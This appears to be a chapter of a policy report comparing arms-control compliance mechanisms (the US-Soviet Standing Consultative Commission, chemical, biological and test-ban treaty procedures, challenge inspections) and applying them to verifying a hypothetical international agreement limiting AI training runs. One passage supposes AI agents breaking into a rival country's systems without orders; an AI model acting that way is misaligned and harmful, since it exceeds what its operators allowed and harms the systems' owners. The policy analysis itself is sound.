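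Washington and Beijing are discussing a channel for AI incidents that could carry such an explanation, but only if they agree on what belongs in it. The Straits Times quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the text will define an incident and who will sit at each end. If an intrusion is still under way, who answers matters a great deal, because that official would need to be able to reach the company and have its agents stopped.

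## Asking for clarification: consultative commissions and their record

Suppose A has an alarm, B has denied a violation, and A's analysts cannot tell whether one occurred. A can ask B to explain the readings before doing anything that hurts B. If A asks publicly, B's leaders will find it hard to admit even an honest mistake, and A's leaders will look foolish if they later accept an innocent explanation. Many arms-control treaties therefore create a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties discuss compliance questions, usually in private. There, A can describe what it saw and ask for an explanation without claiming that B has broken the agreement.

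### The Standing Consultative Commission

The best-known example is the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1972 as a result of SALT, the talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons that began in 1969. American negotiators proposed a forum for compliance questions in the second week of the talks, according to a 1976 paper in the Ford Library. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* records that both sides saw the need for a permanent body and agreed early on the text. Article XIII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, set out the commission's duties, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers, used the same body.

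Its mandate covered compliance questions and "related situations" that a party might consider ambiguous, so a government could raise such a situation without alleging a breach. The parties could also use it to volunteer information, complain about interference with each other's satellites, and work out how to dismantle old weapons.

The US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission held at least two sessions a year in Geneva, to which each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) contains the minutes of a two-day meeting at the Soviet mission, where the American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, sat with several serving or retired officers. Neither side could publish the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. The commission had no inspectors and took no votes, so it could settle a question only if both governments accepted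 the answer.

Much of the work took place at home before a session. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* describes the American procedure, in which analysts compared the intelligence with the text of the agreement, a working group made a recommendation, and the President decided whether to raise the matter. This process could be slow. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, from 1985, shows that officials spent several weeks on a single paper for the next session, and the national security adviser still had to take the open questions to the President.

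In Geneva, a commissioner read a prepared statement that described the activity and asked about it. The other side took the question back to its government and might reply weeks later or at the next session. The delegations also talked less formally between the main meetings. When they agreed on what a rule meant, they could record that meaning in a protocol or agreed statement, which then applied to later cases.

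### Questions it settled in the 1970s

According to minutes in the Ford Library, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger and other senior American officials met in 1975 to discuss four Soviet activities: unusual new silos, possible tests of an air-defence radar against missiles, concealment at test and production sites, and the size of a new missile, the SS-19. The Soviet Union also had complaints. The first three American concerns and two other questions ended as follows.

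| What one side saw | What the other side said | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| New Soviet silos of an unusual design, from 1973 | They were launch-control posts | Washington accepted this in 1977, after watching the silos for several years |
| A Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to track missiles in flight | The radar served the test range, which the treaty allowed | The activity stopped soon after Washington raised it, and in 1978 the two sides defined what counted as a forbidden test |
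| More concealment around Soviet missile work | The concealment broke no rule | Washington judged in 1975 that it had stopped growing |
| Old Soviet launchers still standing after the deadline | Moscow admitted the delay in 1976 | Moscow finished the work and held back new missile submarines until it had done so |
| Shelters over American missile silos | They kept the weather off the workers | Washington cut their size by about half in 1977 |

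The silo dispute is the closest match to the hypothetical case. If the silos had been launchers, the Soviet Union would have broken the freeze. But the Soviet explanation that they were control posts implied that the finished silos would look and work like control posts, so American satellites could check the explanation over time. The commission mainly gave Washington a reason to wait for that evidence.

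The dispute over the SS-19 missile was an honest disagreement about the text of the Interim Agreement, which forbade replacing light missiles with heavy ones but did not define "heavy". The United States had announced its own definition in 1972, but the Soviet Union had never accepted it. The commission could not settle the dispute, so the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, had to write a definition.

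Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, testified about the commission's record at a U.S. Senate hearing in 1979. Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same events, and their list in the CIA archive includes the silos, the SS-19, the late dismantling and the concealment as violations. Both views are possible because the commission never had to say whether anyone had broken the agreement.

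### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites found the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A ring of large radars inland could have helped to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

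The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the commission in autumn 1983. The Soviet Union answered that the radar was for tracking satellites, which the ABM Treaty allowed anywhere. But it looked like the early-warning radars the Soviet Union was building elsewhere, and it faced the wrong way for much of the satellite tracking that Moscow described. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it called the radar a violation without that qualification.

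The Soviet Union then complained that the United States was modernising its early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, and offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if Washington stopped work on them. Washington refused. In September 1987 Moscow allowed three members of Congress to walk through the unfinished building, and it suspended construction soon afterwards. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* contains the American instructions for a 1988 review of the ABM Treaty, which made dismantling this radar and another at Gomel the first priority. The Soviet side offered to turn Krasnoyarsk into a centre for space research.

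In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. Former Soviet officials have since said that the planners knew the site would violate the treaty and chose it because building in the far north would have cost much more.

So the official explanation had been false for six years, and the commission had not obtained a better one and could not easily have done so. Satellites had already shown where the radar stood and which way it faced. The remaining question was what the builders intended it for, and Moscow could not answer that honestly without admitting a violation.

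### Why one decade went better than the next

The critics thought that the commission had always been weak and that this only became clear in the 1980s. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, President Reagan wrote that the United States had held extensive exchanges in the commission and that he had raised the matter personally with Mikhail Gorbachev. Yet after another year, he wrote, the Soviet Union had neither corrected its violations nor adequately explained other doubtful activities. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the commission an "Orwellian memory hole" for American concerns. Critics also doubted the successes of the 1970s. A radar test that stops after a complaint may already have produced the data the tester wanted, and a new rule may simply legalise what the other side was doing.

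The commission's defenders blamed the governments. In a 1983 press report archived in Papers Past, a collection of New Zealand newspapers, former members called confidentiality essential to the commission's success. According to the report, the Reagan administration was reluctant to take its current complaints there and had leaked some of them. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the commission was particularly active under President Carter but heavily downplayed from 1981 to 1985, when public allegations of cheating further reduced the chances of useful dialogue there. An index at the Reagan Library lists a memo from Secretary of State Haig to Reagan about postponing one of the commission's sessions.

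Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, examined five of the seven violations that Reagan had reported to Congress. One concerned the size of underground nuclear tests. Pike and Rich pointed out that the United States could best resolve it by ratifying the treaty limiting those tests, which it had signed ten years earlier, because the Soviet Union would then have to hand over the data needed to check compliance.

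The commission still worked on narrower questions. In 1985 it agreed a rule on operating air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same test range, which had been another source of suspicion. This counts against the views that secrecy and the lack of a vote made the commission useless and that the Reagan administration had shut it down.

The kind of dispute probably mattered more than either account allows. In the 1970s most of the disputed activities were ambiguous, and the party concerned could easily change them, by making a shelter smaller or switching off a radar. At Krasnoyarsk the Soviet Union would have had to tear down an enormous building and admit that it had lied. It changed its mind because a new leadership wanted better relations and because Washington had said that it would sign no new treaty on strategic weapons while the violation stood. The American pressure was largely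 public, so the critics have a point here.

For A and B, this suggests that private talks can clear up a false alarm or a careless breach, but a deliberate and valuable violation will usually continue despite them. If A keeps asking the same question for six years, B can use the talks to gain time. The remedy is to limit how long a question can stay in private talks.

### The commissions that followed

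Later treaties between the two countries copied the design and added inspections, which gave the commissioners better evidence. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a Special Verification Commission, which could not settle the missile dispute that ended the treaty. The 1991 START treaty had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission.

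Under New START, Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the conversion of some American bombers and submarine launchers to non-nuclear use. The treaty's consultative commission discussed the complaint but did not settle it. The commission last met in October 2021. Russia postponed the next session, planned for late 2022, and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. A two-party commission can meet only if both parties agree, so it may be unavailable in the kind of crisis it was created to handle.

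### Quiet questions and formal questions with many parties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has its own inspectorate and nearly 200 members. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification under Article IX, and the other must answer within ten days. Chalmers and Wingo reviewed how states have used this and similar procedures.

In the convention's first six years, Britain repeatedly asked other members in confidence about gaps and oddities in their declarations, without formally invoking Article IX. Most replied in writing and then held talks. Some corrected their declarations, and some invited British officials to visit the facility. In a few cases nobody could resolve the doubt because the records no longer existed. Britain kept the formal procedure in reserve for a state that refused to cooperate.

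The formal procedure has done worse. In 2021, 45 states used it to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. They asked what Russia had done to investigate, not whether the Russian state was responsible, which would have let Russia disown the attack. Russia disputed that he had been poisoned with that agent, published confidential letters, and sent questions of its own to Germany, France and others. In 2023, Germany and six other states asked directly whether Russia had used riot-control agents in combat in Ukraine. Russia said no and again replied with counter-questions. Neither exchange had settled anything by 2024, when Chalmers and Wingo wrote.

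This comparison overstates the advantage of asking privately, because Britain was asking about paperwork and the later questions concerned a poisoning and a war. Chalmers and Wingo also note that private successes are hard to count because both sides keep them quiet. Still, a state has less to lose by replying in private, and it loses little by correcting a declaration that way.

The 1996 test-ban treaty has much shorter deadlines. A state must answer another state's question within 48 hours. If the question goes through the treaty's Executive Council instead, the council has 24 hours to pass it on, the other state has 48 hours to answer, and the council has another 24 hours to return the answer, up to 96 hours in all. The questioner can also ask the treaty's technical staff for relevant data. The staff report what the instruments recorded and leave governments to judge what it means.

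Some negotiators wanted to require states to ask for clarification before requesting an inspection. Others feared that a guilty state would use the process to stall while the traces of a test faded. The treaty says that states should first make every effort to clarify the matter "whenever possible", which leaves each state to decide when that is. Officials began to draft procedures and model letters in 2002 and shelved them a year later.

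### Cuba's complaint of 1997

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and no staff who could judge compliance. Its members may call a formal consultative meeting, which must take place within 60 days of the request. Cuba was the first to do so.

In October 1996 the pilot of a Cuban airliner saw an American crop-spraying aircraft release something as it flew over Cuba. The United States said its pilot had released smoke to show the airliner his position. In December Cuba found an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-destroying insect not previously recorded there. Cuba argued that the size of the insect population pointed to a release around the time of the flight, and accused the United States of biological aggression.

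When 81 member states met in Geneva in August 1997, the United States produced the aircraft's papers and specifications. It argued that the spraying tanks had been full of fuel for the journey and could not have held insects. It also offered innocent explanations for the outbreak, including storms from the Bahamas and ordinary trade. A British chairman and six deputies, from countries as different as Iran and the Netherlands, gave members a month to submit written views. Few members discussed the technical evidence, and only North Korea concluded that the United States had broken the convention.

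The chairman and his deputies reported in December that they had reached no definitive conclusion, because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. Cuba did not pursue the matter further.

If the United States was innocent, it had reason to be dissatisfied, because nobody cleared it. But nobody had the evidence to find it guilty either, and the procedure did contain the dispute. Cuba got a hearing, the members saw the American evidence, and Cuba's accusation drew so little support that pursuing it further would have been awkward. A neutral technical team might have done better if it had gone to Cuba in December 1996 to examine the insects and the flight records.

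Russia called the second meeting in 2022, alleging that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were breaking the convention. It submitted 23 working papers and repeated questions that the United States and Ukraine had already addressed. Some of its evidence was blurred and illegible. This meeting also ended without consensus, and Russia took the matter to the UN Security Council, where only China supported its proposal for an investigation. Chalmers and Wingo conclude that an accuser can use such a procedure to spread doubt, and that large volumes of documents can overwhelm smaller states.

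### Designing the body that hears the question

| Procedure | Who hears the question | How it reaches an outcome | Own technical staff | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | The two parties, in secret | Both must agree | No | None for an answer, at least two sessions a year |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The other state, or the Executive Council | The council may recommend measures | Yes | 10 days for an answer |
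| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | The other state, or the Executive Council | The council may recommend measures | Yes, but they do not judge compliance | 48 hours directly, 96 through the council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A meeting open to all members | Consensus if possible | No | Meeting within 60 days |
| Draft AI treaty, Article XI | The other state, with the council informed at once | The council decides | Yes | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to answer |

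Secrecy makes it easier to correct a mistake, but it also lets a dishonest party repeat the same answer for years while other members and the public know nothing. A fixed time limit on private talks avoids most of this problem. If A and B cannot settle a question within, say, two weeks, either of them may take it to the other members. B then has a reason to answer well before that happens.

In a two-party commission, the parties can talk frankly and need only each other's consent, but nobody can break the tie if they disagree. A larger membership can, though many members will know little about the evidence and will vote with their allies. If the commission requires consensus, the accused can block an outcome. A majority vote prevents that, but a state that loses along political lines may ignore the verdict or leave. Consensus probably suits the clarification stage, because an answer the accused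 has accepted is worth more than one it rejects. A vote makes more sense when the members must decide on an inspection or a finding.

Technical staff help even if they never rule on whether a state complied. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that 45 states joined the question about Navalny partly because the convention's staff had confirmed the nerve agent, whereas only seven asked about riot-control agents, on which the staff had drawn no conclusion. In an AI agreement, such staff could confirm that a meter worked and that its readings were genuine. A and B would then have only the meaning of the readings left to argue about.

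### Article XI of the draft AI treaty

Article XI of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on superintelligence sets out a clarification procedure. A party with a concern simultaneously notifies the other party, the treaty's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. The other party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the first party can ask the council for help. The council can supply information it holds, have the technical staff compile documents or meet in closed session, and recommend a solution. It can also consider a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the party give up chips or call for sanctions.

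The drafters halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit because digital developments spread quickly. They add in their notes, on the website If Anyone Builds It, that even five days may prove too long. The limit is also short because the draft would let a party act on its own against a suspected superintelligence project, even by military force as a last resort. The drafters hope that the procedure is quick enough for parties to wait for the council before acting alone.

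The draft informs the council of every concern at once, so A has no chance to ask B privately first, as Britain did with its questions about chemical declarations. A company's misfiled form would come before the whole membership on the first day. The article also sets deadlines for the accused but none for the council, which could become the slowest part of the process. It does not define an adequate clarification either, so B could meet the five-day deadline by replying only that "the site was serving customers." The treaty could list what an answer must include, such as the site's power readings for the period, a summary of what the chips did, and the name of an official who will answer further questions.

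### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 appears closer to a hotline than to a commission. Berkowitz reported that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" and that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. A hotline carries urgent messages between governments, while a commission also has regular sessions, specialists who know each other, and a record of how earlier questions ended.

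The definition of an incident is still open, and the two governments have also published nothing about several points that would matter in a dispute:

- how soon the other side must reply, and what happens if it does not
- whether the messages stay confidential
- whether a government must ask its companies for information and pass it on
- whether a government may use the channel to ask about a suspected training run, as opposed to an accident or a cyberattack.

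Neither country has promised to limit training, so asking about a large run would mean asking about a rival's lawful business. But the two countries could already use the channel when one country's AI agents break into the other's systems without orders. A message saying "these are ours, we did not send them, and we are stopping them" is more useful in the first hour than a week later.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking. The record of the Standing Consultative Commission supports this. Its members dealt with shelters and late paperwork for ten years before the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. They still deadlocked over the radar, but they were able to agree on other matters in 1985. A channel used only in emergencies would give officials no such practice.

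### How long the parties can afford to talk

Talking takes time, and the suspected run may continue meanwhile. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much time there is. In his model two countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI. One is the leader and the other is six months behind. Both keep buying chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader must find out and restart before the follower catches up. The time available for this is the response window:

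response window = catch-up time − delay before the leader responds.

The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the follower has more chips each month and could close it faster. It would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year, and 5.7 after two.

A shorter window makes monitoring more expensive because the inspectors must find a violation sooner. In Gan's example, they need an expected 0.383 findings per window to deter cheating, which is 0.032 per month for a 12-month window and 0.067 for a 5.7-month window. Neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings per month, because more monitoring would cost it more than the agreement is worth. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. If the countries respond without delay, the window shrinks to that length in month 18.9.

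If the leader waits for an answer before it responds, the wait counts as delay. Gan calculates the effects of one-month and two-month delays, and the other rows of the table follow from his figures.

| Time spent on talks before responding | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| 5 days, as in draft Article XI | About 18 |
| 1 month | 14.8 |
| 2 months, as in the wait for a meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention | About 11 |
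| 3 months, the average wait for a half-yearly session | About 7 |
| 6 months, the longest wait for such a session, or the length of Cuba's case | Never |

A commission that met every six months would be too slow for this agreement, and five days of talks would shorten it by about three weeks. The estimates in months deserve little trust, because Gan says he chose the values that the countries place on winning and on safety for illustration. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and no agreement could hold at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, the two countries would have less than a month for talks on the first day.

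The model also leaves out the main benefit of talking, which is that it can clear up false alarms. Gan assumes that every finding of a violation is true, so talking only causes delay, though he acknowledges that false findings could make an agreement harder to sustain. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of quarters bring a false alarm and that the parties end the agreement after any alarm they cannot explain. Within 18 months, false alarms would end 26 per cent of such agreements. If talks cleared up half of the false alarms, the figure would be 14 per cent. That reduction looks worth a loss of three weeks, but may not be worth the loss of eight months that a two-month procedure would cause.

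### The invented case on a two-week timetable

Suppose A and B have learned from this record and written a timetable into their agreement. The alarm at B's site is strong enough to justify asking a question, but not any response that hurts B.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A's monitoring flags the site |
| 1 | A's commissioner privately asks B's what the site did between two dates, and asks B to preserve its logs |
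| 2–3 | B acknowledges the question within 36 hours and names an official who can get answers from the site's operator |
| 6 | B answers, with the site's power readings and a summary of its work |
| 7–13 | Technicians from both sides go through the readings in closed session |
| 14 | The commissioners record the matter as settled, as a dispute about the text, or as unresolved |

A asks about the site's activity without mentioning a violation. To protect a source, it can include the question among routine ones about several sites. B may ask questions in return, but these have their own deadlines and do not pause B's deadline for answering A. Each question must name the rule it concerns. Otherwise, B could obscure the matter by asking many questions, as Russia tried to do in 2022.

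The request to preserve the logs may be the most urgent step. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs 28 hours for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so B could finish it before its acknowledgement was due. With a threshold that low, talks cannot interrupt a violation, and A can at best establish afterwards what happened. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 116 days, so the two weeks would cover 12 per cent of it.

By day 6 A has learned something from B's reply. With the figures used earlier, an analyst who put the chance of a hidden run at 8 per cent after the alarm would lower it to about 1 per cent if B offered to let A check the meters, and raise it to 16 per cent if B refused. A more suspicious colleague who had put it at 89 per cent would still put it at 58 per cent after the offer, which is why the technicians need the second week.

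B might need longer for a good reason, for instance because a customer rented the chips through a middleman. The agreement could allow a single one-week extension if B hands over some evidence first. In Gan's model, the basic two weeks already bring the end of the agreement forward by about two months, and a third week would bring it forward by roughly another month. Repeated extensions would soon use up the time that A needs to respond.

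If the technicians find that a customer's overnight jobs caused the steady load, the commissioners record that cause for reference in later alarms at the site. If the dispute is only about what the text means, they try to write an agreed statement. If the question is still open on day 14, A may tell any other members and ask to visit the site. The commissioners' record should then state which measurements would distinguish a hidden run from customer traffic, so the inspectors know what to look for.

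## Establishing the facts: inspections, shared data and neutral investigators

By day 14 of the timetable, A and B have talked but still disagree about what the chips at B's site were doing. A needs evidence that does not rest on B's word. A can ask to send inspectors, B can release data from a list the two agreed on beforehand, or both can let an outsider investigate.

| Route | What it can establish | What it exposes | How long it takes |
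|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | What is at the site on the day, such as chips, cabling, cooling and any data still stored there | Everything the inspectors can see, including work the agreement does not cover | From a day to many months, depending on whether B can refuse |
| Release of agreed data | What the meters and logs recorded, provided nobody altered them | The listed data and whatever A can infer from it | Days, if the meters are already in place |
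| Outside investigation | What happened, in what order, and perhaps why | A great deal to the investigator, less to A | Weeks |

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious shocks each year. Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy.

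President Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the United States had lowered its request from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, while the Soviet Union had offered two or three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately mentioned two to four. Dean said the only figure he had named was eight to ten. By March 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

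Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls each number a political judgment about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. Neither number came from seismology. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that seismologists cannot explain 35 shocks a year and that one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, they have a 3/35, or 9 per cent, chance of visiting the right one under the Soviet figure of three inspections a year, and a 7/35, or 20 per cent, chance under the American figure of seven. In the earlier inspection game, a 20 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter B if it would lose four times as much by being caught as it could gain. But if better instruments reduced the unexplained shocks to 15, three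 inspections would also give a 20 per cent chance.

Shared data could therefore have replaced some inspections, and the two sides discussed this. The Soviet Union offered sites for three automatic seismic stations on its territory. Kennedy objected that all three lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so they would help detect shocks but not identify many of them as natural. Khrushchev agreed to move two. At ten meetings in January 1963, the negotiators exchanged a list of 73 Soviet stations and measurements of background noise at possible sites, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. On 31 January the Soviet side ended the talks and took the matter back to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

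On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to a later State Department *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed underground tests. They had kept only the bans that each could monitor from outside. A and B could similarly limit only what a satellite can see, such as the size of a cluster, and leave its use unregulated. That would avoid most disputes like the present one, but B could then train whatever it liked on the chips it was allowed to have.

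### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1999 American inspectors entered a suspected nuclear site near the North Korean village of Kumchang-ri. North Korea had frozen its nuclear weapons programme under the Agreed Framework of 1994 in return for fuel oil and other help. Satellite pictures had shown tunnels and pipelines near the village in 1989, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The military crew that had built the country's main nuclear complex was also working there, and the heaps of excavated soil suggested that the site had room for a reactor.

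In October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician claimed that the Kumchangni site would soon yield enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, blamed the alarm on American intelligence officials who, he said, had leaked it to influence policy. He urged an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

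North Korea first called the site a food store and asked for $300 million to let the Americans in. The two countries reached an agreement on 16 March 1999, after four rounds of talks. North Korea would accept a visit in May and further visits later, and the United States would start a project to improve potato growing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. Washington had an urgent reason to settle, because Congress would release $35 million for the fuel oil only if the President certified that North Korea was doing no nuclear work outside the 1994 accord.

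Fourteen Americans arrived on 18 May and spent 20 to 22 May at the site. They measured and filmed all the underground areas and chose their own route, crossing the tunnels several times. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the official findings of 25 June. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, and the site did not violate the Agreed Framework "at present". The tunnels were also the wrong shape for a reactor of the type North Korea had built before. The State Department (2000) announced that a second team had found the tunnels unchanged in May 2000.

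The price of the access is still disputed. North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the visit, worth about $300 million by NTI's account, the same sum it had demanded. American officials insisted that they gave the food only for humanitarian reasons. Some of it would probably have come anyway, since the United States had pledged 500,000 tons in 1998, before any deal on access. But the United States announced another 100,000 tons six days after the agreement, so it is hard to believe that the aid and the access were wholly separate.

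The inspection removed the suspicion that North Korea was building a reactor there, which months of satellite pictures and denials had not done. It could not show what North Korea would do with the tunnels later. Critics pointed out that the site could still become a nuclear plant after substantial rebuilding, and a State Department spokesman answered that a yearly visit would discourage this. Inspecting one site also could not rule out nuclear work at others. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium elsewhere, and the Agreed Framework collapsed.

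The eight months between the politician's claim and the verdict did little harm, because a reactor takes years to build and bare rock shows that nobody has started. But an inspector who arrives at a data centre eight months after a training run finds the same chips, perhaps now serving customers, and the only traces of the run are files that B could have deleted. For A and B, an inspection is therefore good evidence about whether hidden chips exist but weak evidence about what known chips did last month.

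### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a much stronger right than the Americans had in North Korea. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory without that member's consent. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The inspectors may then have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they can enter the site's perimeter.

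No member is known to have requested such an inspection, even though the convention's own investigators have concluded that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013.

Governments rarely explain why they did not request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not request these inspections when a great power supports the violator. That power would struggle to block the inspection in the convention's council, but it can punish the accuser elsewhere. The accuser also risks finding nothing, because a guilty state may have removed the evidence in time and would then claim that the inspectors had cleared it. States also have other ways to investigate, such as the fact-finding mission that the convention's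 inspectorate sent to Syria, which did not require any member to make a formal accusation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that an unusual reading in an AI monitoring network should trigger an inspection automatically. No government would have to accuse another, but every false alarm would also trigger an inspection. Suppose B has 1,000 sites, a monitor tests each of them every quarter, and the inspectors can make 20 visits a year. To keep false alarms from outnumbering visits, the monitor can wrongly flag at most 20 of its 4,000 tests a year, or 0.5 per cent. On A's original instrument, that requires an alarm level of about 76, which would catch only 28 per cent of secret runs in a given quarter.

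Inspections that need no accusation may work better. Baker notes that international nuclear inspectors investigate undeclared sites much more often under the newer Additional Protocol, which sets a much lower political bar for doing so. Baker found no known major failure of that system, though undiscovered failures would not appear in the record. The previous system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. If inspectors visit some of B's data centres every month, A can put the suspected site on the list without telling anyone why.

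### Draft Article X and the accused's veto

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their draft AI treaty on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed the voting rule. Under Article X of the draft, an inspection goes ahead only if the Executive Council approves it by consensus. The host country must then give access within 24 hours, and until then officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any party's territory, unless the council changes the limit.

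At first the council would have only two members, the United States and China. If the United States suspected a hidden cluster in China, an inspection would need China's vote, and the United States could likewise block an inspection on its own territory. A guilty party would vote no, but an innocent one might too, to protect a military site, so the accuser would learn little from a refusal. The treaty's technical body could not bypass a refusal, because each council member can also veto that body's decisions.

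Article X on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a majority instead of consensus. That makes no difference on a council of two, where a majority means both members. On a council of five, it would stop the accused from blocking an inspection alone, but the accused and two allies could still block one.

A better fix would be to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention and let an inspection go ahead unless the council votes to stop it, with the two parties to the dispute excluded from the vote. On a council of two, nobody would be left to vote, so every request would succeed. The annual limit on inspections would then be B's main protection against an accuser who wanted to look around its data centres. Kennedy had wanted a quota of inspections that did not need the other side's consent, and three of those would be worth more to A than 20 that B could refuse.

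The other numbers in Article X suit some violations better than others. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips fills about 1,250 servers of roughly 130 kilograms each, and B could not move 160 tonnes of equipment in a day without the watchers noticing. But it could erase the training files within minutes. The limit of 20 inspections a year is tight if A has only its first screen to go on, since that screen left about 51 suspect sites out of 1,000. Inspectors visiting them in random order would need two and a half years to see them all, and would have a 37 per cent chance of finding the hidden cluster in the first year.

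The chemical convention also lets the inspected state cover equipment and log off its computers before the inspectors enter, so that they see only what they need. These measures protect trade secrets in a chemical plant while leaving the chemicals in place, but in a data centre they would hide most of what the inspectors came to examine.

### How better monitoring can keep doubt alive

Daley thinks better instruments will not remove this difficulty and may make it worse. He considers an agreement much like the one between A and B, in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a threshold. To check a declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same facts would show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military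 work and how a leading laboratory runs its experiments.

Better analysis reveals more from the same data. Over a year, even simple confirmations that a site complied may show the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if someone combines them with satellite pictures and job advertisements. A party must also consider what a rival with better AI could infer from stored data in five years. Daley expects the party to respond by giving the monitor less information. The other side then doubts compliance more and asks for more access, and politicians who oppose the agreement cite the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard would require more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying.

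Nobody has yet run such an agreement, so this is untested, and the nuclear record supports it only in part. Baker reports that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the inspection system. The strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones, so access has sometimes widened with experience and after a scandal.

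The cycle is more likely where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Daley contrasts missile silos, which satellites can count, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre, like a fermenter, can be used for both permitted and forbidden work, but its power supply makes it as hard to hide as a silo. Daley also assumes that each side wants early warning of what the other is building. If one side expects a lasting advantage from a secret lead, it won't want to disclose anything, and no monitoring design will help.

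### Narrow disclosure and joint reruns

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for monitoring equipment to separate the answer about compliance from everything else. The inspected party should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. At B's site, a sealed computer could read the power meter, check the readings for the pattern that AI training produces, and send A only "yes" or "no" for each day. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting B convince A mathematically that a statement about its records is true without showing the records.

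These methods have limits:

- A series of small answers can add up. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the agreement has to limit the questions as well as the size of each answer.
- Both sides must trust the sealed computer. A will worry that B has fed it false readings, and B that A has hidden a transmitter in it. They would probably have to build it together and let each side take apart a few copies chosen at random.
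- The evidence so far is thin. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, and says that it does not show the same for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state.
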